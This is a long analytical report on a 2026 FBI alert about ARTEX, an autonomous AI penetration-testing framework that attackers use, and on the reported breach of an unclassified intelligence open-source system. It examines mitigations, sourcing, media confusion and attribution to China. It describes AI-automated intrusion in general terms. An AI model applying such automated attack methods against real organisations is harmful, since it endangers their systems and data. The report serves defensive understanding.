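For a mid-sized organisation with its own IT staff, the work might divide roughly like this:

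| Time needed | Measures |
|---|---|
| Hours | Keep affected ConnectWise connections disabled; save sign-in and audit records; restrict known administration pages to trusted networks; turn off unneeded publishing logins; review recent sign-ins by applications |
| Days | Remove unauthorised credentials and permissions once investigators have confirmed them; set alerts for new credentials; limit how fast a visitor can look up one portal record after another |
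| Weeks or longer | Complete the inventory; cut every application's permissions to what it needs; bring public addresses under central control; change how the organisation installs its web applications |

The quick measures mostly involve changing a setting that someone already knows about, while the slow ones require investigation. To cut an application's permissions safely, for example, an administrator has to learn what it does, who depends on it and what will stop working. The inventory takes even longer in organisations where departments have bought or built their own systems. Hogue-Spears sensibly wants every portal and old service to have a named owner who tests its logins regularly, but organisations have to find these systems before they can assign owners.

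The FBI says ARTEX is very good at finding neglected systems, which are the ones an organisation is least able to protect quickly. A diligent administrator who read the alert on Friday evening could have fixed several weaknesses by Saturday, but a forgotten supplier portal would probably still have been exposed at the end of the month.

The FBI asked organisations to preserve several kinds of Microsoft records before removing unauthorised accounts. According to Eswar, it added that saving evidence should not delay urgent containment. So if an attacker is already moving through the network, a team should cut off access first and accept that its records may have gaps.

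### Where the FBI's evidence came from

The FBI attached numbered notes to most of the specific claims in its summary and its description of the tool. These claims include the figures from Microsoft and Censys, and the figure of about 67,000 South Koreans who lost personal information, which has three notes. TechSpot gives a slightly higher figure of at least 68,000.

Some of the broader claims have no note where they appear, including the claim that small groups can now run campaigns on a new scale and the one about agents mapping trust between organisations. These read more like the FBI's assessment of the evidence than findings from a particular case.

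The sources for the techniques are harder to identify. The FBI gives no footnotes for any of them, from the first scan to the attempts to move between machines, though some entries are very specific, like the directory of more than 110,000 users and machines. It may have learned of them from its own investigations, from victims who reported to it, or from companies' technical reports that it cited elsewhere, and the lack of footnotes doesn't show which.

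In December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) attributed its details for telling ARTEX from other AI tools to "reports made to the FBI and FBI investigations". Neither the summary of the November alert nor its description of the tool contains a similar statement. If the FBI had ARTEX cases of its own by 13 November, it did not use them for its headline numbers.

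TechSpot wrote that the FBI had "confirmed" Microsoft's finding about ConnectWise, but the alert summarized other people's research, and the bureau had not published any confirmation. The FBI had at least thought the research good enough to repeat under its own name, and it may have had private reasons for trusting it.

### From "enabled access" to "attempted sign-ins"

The FBI also changed its claim about the ConnectWise compromise within a week. In a copy of the alert stored on 16 November, the FBI says the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a local Kansas news site's republication of the alert's text on 19 November, instead has "resulted in attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 downstream tenants".

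Other publications help narrow down the date. On 17 November, Newsweek and *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) were still using the earlier wording. Both could have been working from saved copies, so the safest conclusion is that the FBI revised the sentence after the stored copy was made and no later than 19 November. Salina Post's text closely matches the original elsewhere, so a local editor is unlikely to have rewritten this one phrase. It has no note marking or explaining the correction, and it is the latest dated version of the sentence. In its December notice, the FBI sent readers to the same document at the same address.

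The change is large. Under the first wording, attackers could get into more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts, whereas the second says only that they tried to, and an unknown number of the attempts may have failed. The new wording is the better one to use, and it agrees with EconoTimes's earlier, narrower account of Microsoft's findings.

Microsoft's phrasing probably led others to turn a count of attempts into a count of victims, through a series of small changes in wording. As Kapko quoted it in October, ARTEX had helped Storm-0940 "reach more than 2,250 tenants". To a network engineer, "reach" might mean no more than sending a sign-in request. The FBI changed it to "enabled access to", and by 17 November TechSpot was counting ConnectWise and "thousands of its customers" among the tool's victims.

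The correction will not have reached everyone, because the first version had been circulating freely for at least three days and anyone who had saved it had no reason to download the document again. The error had little effect on the practical advice, since ConnectWise customers had to check their own records whichever number was right.

### What the alert left out

The FBI lists government second among ten sectors, after financial services, but gives no detail. The list covers attacks around the world, so "government" could mean a foreign ministry, a US state agency or a city council. The FBI also doesn't say how many government bodies the attackers targeted or whether they broke into any. Greig reported in October that Storm-0940 had breached organisations in several sectors, including government, but the article doesn't name them.

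The FBI names no government agency as a victim in the advisory's summary, its description of the tool, its list of five risks or its coverage of techniques up to movement between machines. In those sections it also mentions no intelligence system and predicts no attack on a particular organisation. Eswar, Todd and Newsweek report no such statements in their accounts of the indicators and mitigations.

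This omission does not show whether the FBI knew of any intrusion at the CIA on 13 November. The bureau often has reasons to keep a victim's name out of a public document, and a public alert would be a strange place to reveal a continuing intrusion at an intelligence agency.

The FBI also gave no dates for individual intrusions, saying only that attacks began by August. A security team searching its old records would have known to go back at least that far. A federal agency administrator could learn from the alert that attackers using ARTEX were interested in governments, favoured neglected systems and suppliers, and might need only hours. The FBI gave no reason to think that one agency was in more danger than another.

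## 13 to 23 November 2026: whom the warning reached and who had to act on it

The FBI posted the alert on its Internet Crime Complaint Center website on Friday 13 November. Greig's article in The Record, a cybersecurity news site, came out the same day, so security teams that follow such sites could have known about the alert before the weekend. The alert became widely known only on Tuesday 17 November, when many people online connected it with a series of outages unrelated to ARTEX.

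### Five million views on a Tuesday

Todd's article for the trade site SecureWorld appeared early on 17 November. The same day, the FBI's Dallas field office shared the alert on X. By that evening the post had more than 5 million views and 12,000 reshares, according to Newsweek.

The Dallas office's post only shared the existing document, as Newsweek explained, but some people took it for a new warning. Mark (2026), in *FBI warns AI hacking tool can break into company networks*, wrote that the office "put out a public warning November 17". Laila (2026), in *FBI Issues Global FLASH Advisory Warning About Cyberattacks Amid Widespread Outages*, wrote that the FBI had issued the advisory on Tuesday. The FBI's main account said on X that afternoon, "We released this advisory last week". The bureau changed a sentence about ConnectWise at around this time, but its December notice still dates the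 document to 13 November.

ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) appeared at 3:35 that afternoon and quoted the FBI's clarification. Together with Newsweek's article, it introduced the alert to readers who do not read security bulletins. Kitson (2026), *FBI warns that hackers worldwide are using AI tool Artex*, carried the story in the Irish technology press the next day.

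*The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), published by Axios on 18 November, described the wider threat. The developer platform Railway and the blockchain company Chainstack had reported attacks involving ARTEX the week before. CrowdStrike had watched one group use ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October. Unit 42 had counted 25 operations with Cairn, the other open-source framework, against at least 19 organisations. The article was probably more useful than another summary of the alert to an executive deciding whether to spend money, because it showed that the problem was larger than one program.

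On 19 November two local news sites in Kansas, Salina Post and its sister site Hays Post, republished the FBI's text. Hays Post printed the summary, the description of the tool and the list of risks, then ended with a link in place of the techniques. Its readers saw the FBI's request that they follow "the recommendations in the Mitigations section", but had to open the original document to read those recommendations.

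### The outages

The Dallas post spread so widely in part because Americans were already looking for someone to blame for a series of disruptions. Microsoft 365 had gone down on Thursday 12 November. On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a nationwide ground stop that lasted for hours. Large banks had problems on Monday, and by Tuesday the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps to secure the government's most sensitive networks, had confirmed that it too had been disrupted.

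| Date (November 2026) | The alert | The disruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 12 | Not yet published | Microsoft 365 outage |
| Friday 13 | The FBI publishes it; Greig reports it | FAA ground stop |
| Monday 16 | No new step by the FBI | Trouble at large banks; hackers tamper with websites through the Optimizely platform |
| Tuesday 17 | The Dallas office shares it; ABC News, Newsweek and Todd cover it | The NSA's disruption becomes public |
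| Wednesday 18 | Sabin and Kitson cover it | Officials testify about the outages in Congress |
| Thursday 19 | Salina Post and Hays Post republish it | The NSA's outage, which lasted for days, is in the news this week |

An FBI official told ABC News that ARTEX did not appear to be connected to the Microsoft, FAA, JPMorgan Chase or NSA problems, or to the Optimizely incident. The Optimizely incident was a real attack. Hackers exploited a flaw in the service, which companies use to test and adjust their websites, and planted malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organisations. Sabin reported that AI did not seem to have played a part in the attack.

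The other incidents had more ordinary explanations. Newsweek reported that faulty networking equipment had caused the FAA's trouble and that Microsoft blamed a technical issue for its own. The NSA said its disruption happened during scheduled maintenance but did not explain exactly what had gone wrong.

On 18 November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave the House Homeland Security Committee the same answer, appearing alongside the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia. Clayton called the incidents "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). He limited the claim to "what we know today". Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, was less cautious, saying that the outages were unrelated and did not result from cyberattacks (KSL, *Takeaways from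 Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*).

On 24 November Starks listed the NSA among the agencies that had recently suffered intrusions. The New York Times reported the same day, in the article that The Straits Times reprinted, that officials and businesses did not attribute the outage to a cyberattack. Starks may have meant a different incident or mistakenly counted the outage as an intrusion, but neither explanation involves ARTEX.

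AI was indirectly connected with some of the outages, which made the confusion easier to fall into. *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials at the hearing tied the disruptions partly to patching. Starks wrote separately of a growing consensus that the patches fixed flaws AI had discovered. On this account, AI tools were finding weaknesses faster than usual, and organisations were breaking their own systems in the rush to fix them. Someone who suspected that AI was behind the week's failures was therefore partly right, though the FBI's alert did not concern this link.

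### More attention, less understanding

The coincidence almost certainly brought the alert more readers. It had been public for four days when the Dallas office shared it, and many of the people who passed it on were interested in its timing. Raw Story's *'Seems like something'* (2026) collected some of their reactions. The journalist Catherine Herridge wrote "Interesting Timing", and the author Amy Siskind thought too much was happening for it to be a coincidence. Raw Story chose these posts, so they are not a fair sample of the 12,000 reshares.

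The same coincidence distorted the message. The FBI had warned that criminals and states were breaking into networks, and Trump administration officials had said that the outages were not break-ins. These statements were compatible, but Raw Story's headline called the document an "FBI outage warning" and said that it contradicted the officials. Laila's article went from the supposed Tuesday advisory straight to a list of the outages. After someone reposted it on the forum Free Republic, a reader there responded with "Enemy action!"

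The wrong date made this mistake easier to make, because an alert issued on 17 November would have looked like the government's response to a week of failures. The alert actually came out before the trouble at the banks and before the NSA's disruption became public, so it could not have been a reaction to either.

The FBI corrected the date within hours, but it may have encouraged another misunderstanding by explaining that it had released the advisory because it was important for "Americans to protect themselves". Very few people who saw the Dallas post could use a list of cloud permissions and login logs. The alert's practical advice was for organisations to look for forgotten portals and check what their suppliers can access, which has little to do with why planes were on the ground.

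### Channels outside the news

The FBI can also reach the people who run networks through InfraGard, its partnership with vetted members of the private sector, many of whom work for companies that supply power, water, banking and other essential services. Members receive threat information from the FBI and can talk to agents at their local field office.

Information-sharing and analysis centres do a similar job for particular industries. Members pay attention because the centres filter out what doesn't concern their sector. In May, for example, WaterISAC issued a bulletin that passed on FBI alerts to water utilities. The American Hospital Association is not such a centre, but it also collects government cyber alerts for its members.

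Agents can also contact a victim directly. If they found the name of Penhallow Tiles in files on an attacker's server, they could phone the company and say so. This is a much stronger warning than a FLASH, which alerts thousands of organisations to a possible intrusion, because the company learns that one has probably already happened.

The documented channels for the ARTEX alert are the FBI's website and its posts on X. The bureau usually also distributes cyber alerts through InfraGard and the sector centres, and notifies victims directly when agents identify them, but Greig, Sabin and ABC News do not report that it did either for ARTEX. At least one sector centre probably forwarded the alert, since anyone was free to share it. Private bulletins and telephone calls leave little public trace, so their absence from the news is weak evidence that they did not happen.

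### From publication to action

The FBI could publish the alert alone, but every later step depended on others. The alert had to reach an organisation, and someone there had to read it closely enough to see that it applied to their systems and have the time and authority to make changes.

The view count on X is poor evidence even that people received the alert. It counts how often the post appeared on screens, and many people will have scrolled past without opening the document. It also doesn't show how many viewers were hospital network administrators and how many were people worried about a flight, but an alert that reached 500 administrators who could act on it could do more good than one that 5 million people saw.

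There is better evidence that security professionals read the warning. Those Todd interviewed discussed particular weaknesses on the FBI's list and what organisations should do about them. Arete, a company that helps organisations respond to intrusions, published a summary of the alert. Reading such alerts is part of these people's work, but a small supplier with an ordering portal may have no one in that role.

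Evidence that anyone acted on the warning is much harder to find. Greig, ABC News and Sabin name no organisation that changed a setting or removed an old account because of it. Companies rarely announce such changes, because attackers would learn what had been wrong. Some organisations that wanted help may also have struggled to get it. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that incident-response firms worldwide were at capacity and that some were turning cases away.

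The alert was published, but it has not been established whether the operators of the intelligence agencies' open-source system received it, read it or acted on it. The first reports of the breach, by the New York Times and Starks, do not say.

The agencies may well have known about ARTEX anyway. The FBI belongs to the US intelligence community, which the director of national intelligence oversees, so it could have told the other agencies privately and earlier. Clayton and Raia also appeared before the same committee five days after the alert. But even if a director knew of the threat, an administrator or a contractor would still have to delete a forgotten account. Useful evidence at that level would be routine records, such as a dated, forwarded email or a record of a password change.

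The operators would also have had a harder job than most. Ben Bernstein of Huntress told Starks that networks for open-source intelligence are difficult to secure because they must stay open to the public internet. The FBI's first piece of advice was to reduce what an organisation exposes to the internet. That is easier for a company that can switch off an unused supplier portal than for a network whose analysts need to reach public material.

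### When a warning is an order

A FLASH is only advice, but the federal government can also issue compulsory instructions about cybersecurity.

The main law is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. It defines a binding operational directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency" for protecting federal information and systems from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. The Act lets the secretary of homeland security issue these directives, and CISA does so on the secretary's behalf. A later amendment added emergency directives, which can require an agency to take any lawful action on a system when a threat is serious enough.

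CISA used that emergency power in December 2020, after attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a program for managing networks. It ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected products and report by noon the next day. A FLASH could have recommended the same steps, but an administrator who disagreed could have left the software running.

An order of this kind would work less well against ARTEX. SolarWinds was a named product that an agency could find and unplug, whereas ARTEX usually runs on the attacker's computer and exploits whatever mistakes the target has made. CISA could order agencies to disable the affected ConnectWise connections, for example, but agencies could not fix every neglected system by noon the next day. CISA issued its advice on ARTEX as guidance, in the same week as the FBI's December notice, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

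The Act also exempts some federal systems from CISA's directives, including national security systems. These include any system whose function, operation or use "involves intelligence activities". A system that handles classified information can qualify under a separate part of the definition, so an unclassified system can also count as a national security system.

Another exception covers systems run by or for an intelligence agency if a compromise of their information "would have a debilitating impact" on the agency's mission. The Act makes the director of national intelligence responsible for setting and overseeing security policy for these systems. The defence secretary has the same role for comparable military systems.

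These exceptions remove CISA's power to give orders, but not the duty to protect the system. The Act makes each agency's head responsible for information systems "used or operated by an agency or by a contractor of an agency". A presidential memorandum of January 2022, NSM-8, also authorised the NSA's director to issue binding directives for national security systems, modelled on CISA's.

### The rules for the breached system

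On a plain reading of the law, CISA probably could not have ordered anyone to protect the breached system, because the system's work very likely involved intelligence activities. It helped analysts at the CIA and other agencies find intelligence in public material. The word "unclassified", which appears in nearly every headline about the breach, does not change this.

The exception for systems whose compromise would be debilitating less clearly applies. An official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told the New York Times that there had been no disruption to critical capabilities. That suggests the system was not vital, although the legal test covers harm that a compromise could cause, even if this one did not. If the system already counted as a national security system, CISA's authority is the same whether or not this exception applies.

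This is an inference from the system's purpose. Neither the New York Times nor Starks reports how the agencies had categorised the system. An agency may have treated it as an ordinary civilian one, perhaps because it contained only public and purchased data. In that case CISA's existing directives would have applied to it, including any that dealt with the weakness the intruders used, which nobody has publicly identified.

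It is also unclear who ran the system. One agency may have run it for the others, or a contractor may have run it for all of them. This matters because the affected agencies answer to different people. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, belongs to both the Defense Department and the intelligence community, while the CIA is an independent agency. Agencies that share a system can easily assume that someone else is responsible for checking an old account.

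Whoever ran the system, several people had a continuing duty to keep it secure, regardless of the FBI's alert. Agency heads were responsible for the systems their staff used. The NSA's director could have issued an order about ARTEX for national security systems, possibly without the public learning of it. Clayton oversaw the whole intelligence community, and Clayton's own office used the system.

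Clayton's public comments during this period were about other incidents. On 21 November President Trump appeared to confirm that hackers had recently broken into the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country use to share information about suspects. On 22 November Clayton, by then also Trump's acting cyber director, said on several news programmes that breaches were frequent and that there was no cause for alarm. Clayton told ABC that the FBI was dealing with its incident "in the ordinary course".

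## 24 November 2026: the breach becomes public

On Tuesday afternoon, two days after Clayton told television viewers that there was no cause for alarm, the New York Times reported a breach of a system that Clayton's office used. By 6 p.m. in Washington, the Associated Press, CyberScoop and the government technology site Nextgov had published their own confirmations. Every account of what had happened came from unnamed sources.

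### How the story grew

The New York Times added to its article during the day, so early summaries of it differ from later ones. At 4:18 p.m., Backus and Miller (2026) reported in Newsweek's *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* that the breach had affected the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and had probably exposed information at other agencies. They said it was unclear who had carried out the attack or how. Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026), another early summary, names the same two agencies and doesn't mention ARTEX.

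The version that The Straits Times reprinted and updated that evening names a third agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), and includes the claim about ARTEX. *US Spy Agencies Suffer Breach of Some Unclassified Information* (2026), posted that night on the technology news site Slashdot, quotes an earlier opening of the article that named only the CIA and ODNI. The reporters evidently learned of the NGA's involvement, or became confident enough to print it, after the story was first published.

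They may have added ARTEX at the same time, though the evidence for that is weaker. Xinhua could have left the tool out of a short summary. Backus and Miller could have known about ARTEX and still called the method unclear, since the name of a program doesn't explain how its user got in. But if they did add it later, the story's first readers had no reason to connect the breach with the FBI's alert. CyberScoop's readers had no reason to either, because Starks's 5:01 p.m. article didn't mention ARTEX or the NGA.

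### Who reported what

The New York Times had the most sources, citing US officials and other people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because the breach was sensitive and not yet public. The other outlets each had one or two. *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (Cooper, 2026) cites one person who was not authorized to speak by name. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites two people, one who confirmed the breach and another who said the disruption was over. The table below lists the New York Times article under The Straits Times.

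| Claim | Who reported it, and on what basis |
|---|---|
| Intruders got into a system for analysing open-source intelligence | The Straits Times: several unnamed people; Starks and Cooper: one source each; DiMolfetta: one person |
| The breach affected ODNI as well as the CIA | The Straits Times: two people; Starks: CyberScoop's own confirmation |
| It also affected the NGA | The Straits Times: the same two people |
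| It exposed some unclassified information | The Straits Times: officials and others; Starks: one source, who called the exposure limited |
| It caused a disruption | Starks: one source; DiMolfetta: a second person |
| Someone had resolved the problem | The Straits Times, Cooper and DiMolfetta: one person each |
| The hackers used ARTEX | The Straits Times: "some of the people familiar with the matter" |

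The claim about the NGA has less support than the claims about the CIA and ODNI. The NGA's press office did not respond to the New York Times. The two people who named the agency were apparently well informed, since one also knew that the problem was over, but most other coverage that day mentioned only the CIA and ODNI.

None of the three agencies confirmed the breach on the record. CyberScoop wrote that the CIA and ODNI "confirmed a data breach" in the one-sentence description of its article that search engines and link previews display. But in the article itself, Starks wrote that CyberScoop had confirmed the incident, quoted one source, and reported that the CIA declined to comment and that ODNI had not immediately responded. The description is probably a faulty shortening of "CyberScoop has confirmed that the agencies discovered a breach".

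Even so, that source was probably an insider. The person said the hack "did not involve our classified networks", and an outside consultant would be unlikely to say "our".

An unnamed CIA official came closest to admitting the breach. According to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026), the official told the Washington Examiner that there had been "a disruption to an unclassified network" and that the issue was resolved. The CIA declined to comment to CNN the same day. The two responses are compatible, because agencies often decline to comment formally while an official gives reporters an agreed statement anonymously.

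The word "disruption" was convenient that week because the FAA, Microsoft and the NSA had all just had disruptions that officials said were not attacks. Someone who read only the CIA official's sentence could have assumed the same of this one. An ODNI official likewise said there had been no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems, but did not say whether hackers had got in. The people who spoke to Cooper and Starks were more direct.

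The word also leaves open what had happened to the network. Intruders may have damaged something, or administrators may have taken the system offline to get rid of them. "Resolved" could mean that the system was working again, that its operators had removed the intruders, or that they had finished searching for anything left behind. At Penhallow Tiles, the staff could have repaired the portal and called the matter resolved while the intruder's second account still worked.

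Several of the day's sources used much the same words to describe a disruption that had been resolved and had not affected classified systems. One official may have spoken to several reporters, or different officials may have worked from the same prepared lines, so four news organisations citing unnamed sources may not be four independent confirmations. Still, the breach itself is well supported. Several people described it to The New York Times, at least one of the other sources seems to have come from inside an affected agency, and no agency denied it.

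How much the intruders accessed is less clear. The New York Times wrote of "intrusions" in the plural and concluded that a hacker had apparently gained access to "at least one government system". The Washington Post, in a post that WSB-TV's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026) reproduces, referred to "networks". The Associated Press called it a CIA system, while the New York Times described one that several agencies used. These reports could all describe the same shared system, with its separate connections to each agency, but nobody published its name or explained how it was set up.

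### The evidence for ARTEX

On 24 November, the only public evidence that the hackers had used ARTEX was what unnamed people had told reporters. The Straits Times attributes the claim to some of the New York Times's sources, who said investigators believed it. The article doesn't give the reasons for this belief. By the next morning, WSB-TV was stating the claim a little more firmly, reporting that "officials" believed the hackers had used ARTEX. The New York Times's sources included officials and other people, and the newspaper did not say which of them had named the tool.

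Nextgov also reported the use of ARTEX as a belief rather than an established finding, according to Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI*, an entry in a catalogue of AI incidents. This second report adds some weight, but less than it would if either newsroom had said where the belief came from. Both may have spoken to the same people, or to different people who had read the same internal memo.

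Nobody published technical traces of the breach. ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA's Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026), written the following day for network defenders, noted that no indicators of compromise were available and that neither the CIA nor ODNI had confirmed ARTEX's role. In the South Korean case, by contrast, CrowdStrike had described what it found in the attacker's files, so other researchers could challenge its conclusions.

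Investigators at the intelligence agencies may have had evidence as good as that. They could examine the breached system's records, and the FBI had technical details about ARTEX from its own cases and from the companies' research. They also had good reason not to publish this evidence, since the intruders could learn from it which traces had been noticed. Anonymous sourcing is normal for this kind of story and doesn't make the claim false.

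But the claim that ARTEX was involved is easier to get wrong than the claim that a breach occurred. An operator can usually tell that a stranger has been in a system, but identifying the stranger's software takes more interpretation, and one AI tool can look like another. Cairn and altered copies of ARTEX were also in circulation at the time. With ARTEX in the news every day in late November, an investigator who saw unusually fast and persistent activity might well have thought of it first. As of 24 November, people close to the investigation thought ARTEX was involved, but outsiders could not check this.

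### What an unclassified system can give away

Officials emphasised that the intruders had reached nothing classified. WSB-TV, citing the Washington Post, reported that the agencies generally keep classified systems off the internet, while analysts who work with open sources need access to outside websites. Breaking into the analysts' systems would not normally open a way into the classified ones, which is a reason to believe the officials.

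The importance of the unclassified system is harder to judge. Most of what it held was public or for sale, and a foreign government could have collected much of it without hacking anyone. But Bernstein argued to Starks that an outsider cannot buy the record of how the analysts used the material.

An analyst might spend a week studying one foreign port, ordering commercial satellite images of its fuel tanks, looking up the owners of three ships that call there, and reading the social media accounts of two of its managers. All of this information is unclassified. But from a list of the analyst's searches, that country's intelligence service would learn that the United States was interested in the port, roughly when its interest began, and which ships it had noticed. If the port's managers were hiding something, they could move the cargo to other ships or post misleading pictures for the analyst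 to find.

A search can also reveal the secret that prompted it. Cooper notes that analysts combine open-source material with intelligence from classified spying programmes. If the analyst looked up the port because an informant had mentioned it, the informant's report would still be safe on a classified network, but the search would be visible on the unclassified one. A counterintelligence officer who noticed the sudden interest in an obscure harbour might start looking for an informant.

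Topics missing from the records can also be useful. If the port's owners ran a second harbour down the coast and saw that no analyst had searched for it, they would learn where to send the next shipment. A single week of searches would prove little, because the analysts might be following the second harbour by other means. Months of searches from several agencies would be more reliable, which is one reason the length of the intrusion matters.

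All of this depends on whether the intruders could see what the analysts were doing, and none of the first reports establishes that they could. In an emailed comment, Bernstein described what systems of this type can reveal, but did not claim to know what had happened to this one. The intruders may have learned a good deal if they reached saved searches or the analysts' accounts, but if they reached only a store of news articles and satellite pictures, they gained little that they could not have bought.

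Officials' accounts suggest the smaller loss. Starks's source called the exposure limited and said that no other systems were "currently at risk". But officials have an interest in calming the public, and the source did not quantify "limited". A few dozen search records could be a small share of the system's contents and still be the most sensitive part. However, the officials, unlike their critics, had access to the system's records.

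The Washington Post called the incident a rare breach involving US intelligence agencies, while The New York Times noted that federal agencies in general suffer breaches fairly often. Both can be right, and together they partly explain the attention the incident received. It raised questions about what the CIA had been reading, which an intrusion at the Agriculture Department, also in the news the previous week, would not have done.

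### The missing dates

None of the first reports dated the intrusion or its discovery more precisely than the New York Times, which used the word "recently". Outlets that summarised its article repeated the word or used a similar one. Cooper gave no date for the breach. The vagueness seems to have been specific to this case, because the same New York Times article reported that the Agriculture Department had discovered its own incident the week before.

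In later summaries, ThreatRoundup wrote, citing The Record, that at least two other spy agencies were reportedly "hit the same day", and Bureau of AI wrote that the NGA was reportedly affected at the same time as the others. Neither summary gives a date. Both phrases are most likely loose versions of the earlier New York Times account, which described one breach that affected three agencies through a system they used.

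The agencies must have discovered the breach before the New York Times published its article on the afternoon of 24 November. One of the newspaper's sources said the issue was already resolved, so the agencies probably discovered it at least some hours earlier, and possibly weeks earlier. If the hackers used ARTEX, they did so no earlier than July, when its developer released it. They could have got in before then by other means, such as a stolen password, and used ARTEX later.

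That leaves a window of more than three months, and the FBI published its alert near its end. The word "recently" narrows the date of discovery a little, but not the date of the intrusion.

The way ARTEX works is weak evidence that the intruders were not inside for long. Joe Lin, chief executive of Twenty, an American company that develops offensive hacking tools, said in December that attackers who use such tools gain speed but are "trading off on stealth". A noisy intruder is more likely to set off an alarm early. But alarms only shorten an intrusion if somebody is watching for them, and nobody has said how closely the agencies monitored this system. A careful group might also have used ARTEX to get in and then switched to quieter methods.

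How the attackers got in was also unknown. The FBI's alert listed several possibilities, from flawed web applications to a supplier's stolen credentials, and any of them could apply to a system that has to stay connected to the internet. After the ConnectWise compromise, Microsoft published enough about the method for customers to check their own accounts. The news on 24 November did not include enough detail for other agencies with similar systems to check theirs, although investigators may have briefed them privately.

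Cooper and the New York Times both reported that it was unclear which information the intruders had compromised. "Exposed", the word used in most of the coverage, can mean that the intruders copied files or only that they could have opened them. Investigators can sometimes tell the difference from a system's logs. Earlier that month, Barracuda's logs were too thin for this, so the company had to replace all of its credentials.

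Investigators did not know who was responsible either. Two of the New York Times's sources said that some initial signs, including the use of ARTEX, suggested that China was. The use of ARTEX was weak evidence by itself, because many unrelated groups used the tool. The sources did not describe the other signs. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials had grown more confident of a link to China by early December.

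## 25 November to 6 December 2026: attribution and further government warnings

On 25 November, the day after the breach became public, officials were still talking mainly about disruption. Stanciuc (2026), in *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director*, quoted Clayton as saying of outages, "we're going to see more". Microsoft reported the same day that two Chinese state-backed groups, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, had begun using ARTEX (Greig, *Microsoft*, 2026). North Korean state groups were using it too. US agencies blame Salt Typhoon for breaking into at least nine American telecommunications companies in 2024, but that record and the group's use of ARTEX didn't show who had used the tool against the intelligence agencies.

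On Friday 4 December the New York Times reported that officials had become more certain and now thought hackers linked to China were most likely behind the intelligence breach and two others, at the FBI and the Agriculture Department.

### How sure the officials were

Summaries of the Times article differ on how confident the officials were. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), they were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had broken into the intelligence system. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) quotes them as "more confident". The second phrase means only that their confidence had grown since November, which could be true even if they thought Chinese involvement was only as likely as not.

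"Quite confident" is the stronger claim, but Inquisitr gives it as a paraphrase and says its newsroom uses AI tools to produce stories. The phrase also isn't one of the confidence levels (low, moderate and high) that US intelligence agencies attach to their formal judgements. The safest reading is that officials thought China-affiliated hackers were probably responsible and had more reason to think so than on 24 November.

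Attribution of the other two breaches was less certain. Constantin cites "some officials and experts" who thought China-linked hackers had probably used ARTEX to attack the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Headlines tended to merge the three cases. The Jerusalem Post's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies including classified CIA, FBI* (2026) also called the systems classified, although the intelligence system was unclassified and the Reuters article beneath the headline mentioned only "sensitive networks". Reuters said it could not independently verify the Times's report.

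No named official had made the attribution, and IANS notes that by Friday evening none of the affected agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible. Officials may have confirmed more about the breach itself. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) says that ODNI had confirmed an intrusion into the system, whereas on 24 November an unnamed ODNI official had only given assurances about what the incident had not disrupted.

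The US government sometimes makes such accusations openly. On 8 October, ten agencies from seven countries published the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026). The 58-page document accuses a company, Integrity Technology Group, of enabling the hackers and describes the hackers' methods. Other governments and researchers could check it against their own records. Such a document takes a long time to prepare, so the lack of a similar one ten days after the disclosure of the intelligence breach does not mean the officials were wrong, but it left outsiders to rely on the officials' word.

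Formal statements can also contain mistakes. In August the Justice Department announced that Chinese hackers had attacked several US institutions, then corrected itself. YAC News reports that a Nanjing contractor's tools had targeted the Senate and the Federal Reserve but not breached them.

### The evidence behind the attribution

The officials pointed to the hackers' choice of targets, their use of ARTEX and further forensic details, according to YAC News.

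The forensic details could be the best evidence of the three. For instance, if the intruders had used a server that investigators already knew from an earlier Chinese operation, that would narrow the list of suspects far more than the name of a free program. But the officials did not publish the details, for the same understandable reasons as in November.

The targets are easier to assess, and together they suggest a state, though several states would want the same things. A record of what American intelligence analysts are reading is very valuable to a foreign government but hard to sell to anyone else. A spy service could use the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's database for police forces, to find out whether American police were looking for one of its people. Farm payments are a less obvious target for spies and might appeal more to a thief.

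SpyCloud, a cybersecurity company in Texas, provided the most specific public clue. It studied a server that the hackers appeared to be renting and shared its research with the Times. YAC News reports that activity on the server matched working hours in China.

Investigators have long used attackers' working hours as a clue. Because people sleep, eat lunch and take holidays, several weeks of login times can reveal roughly where they live. Clever attackers can shift their hours, but most don't because it is unpleasant to do every day for months.

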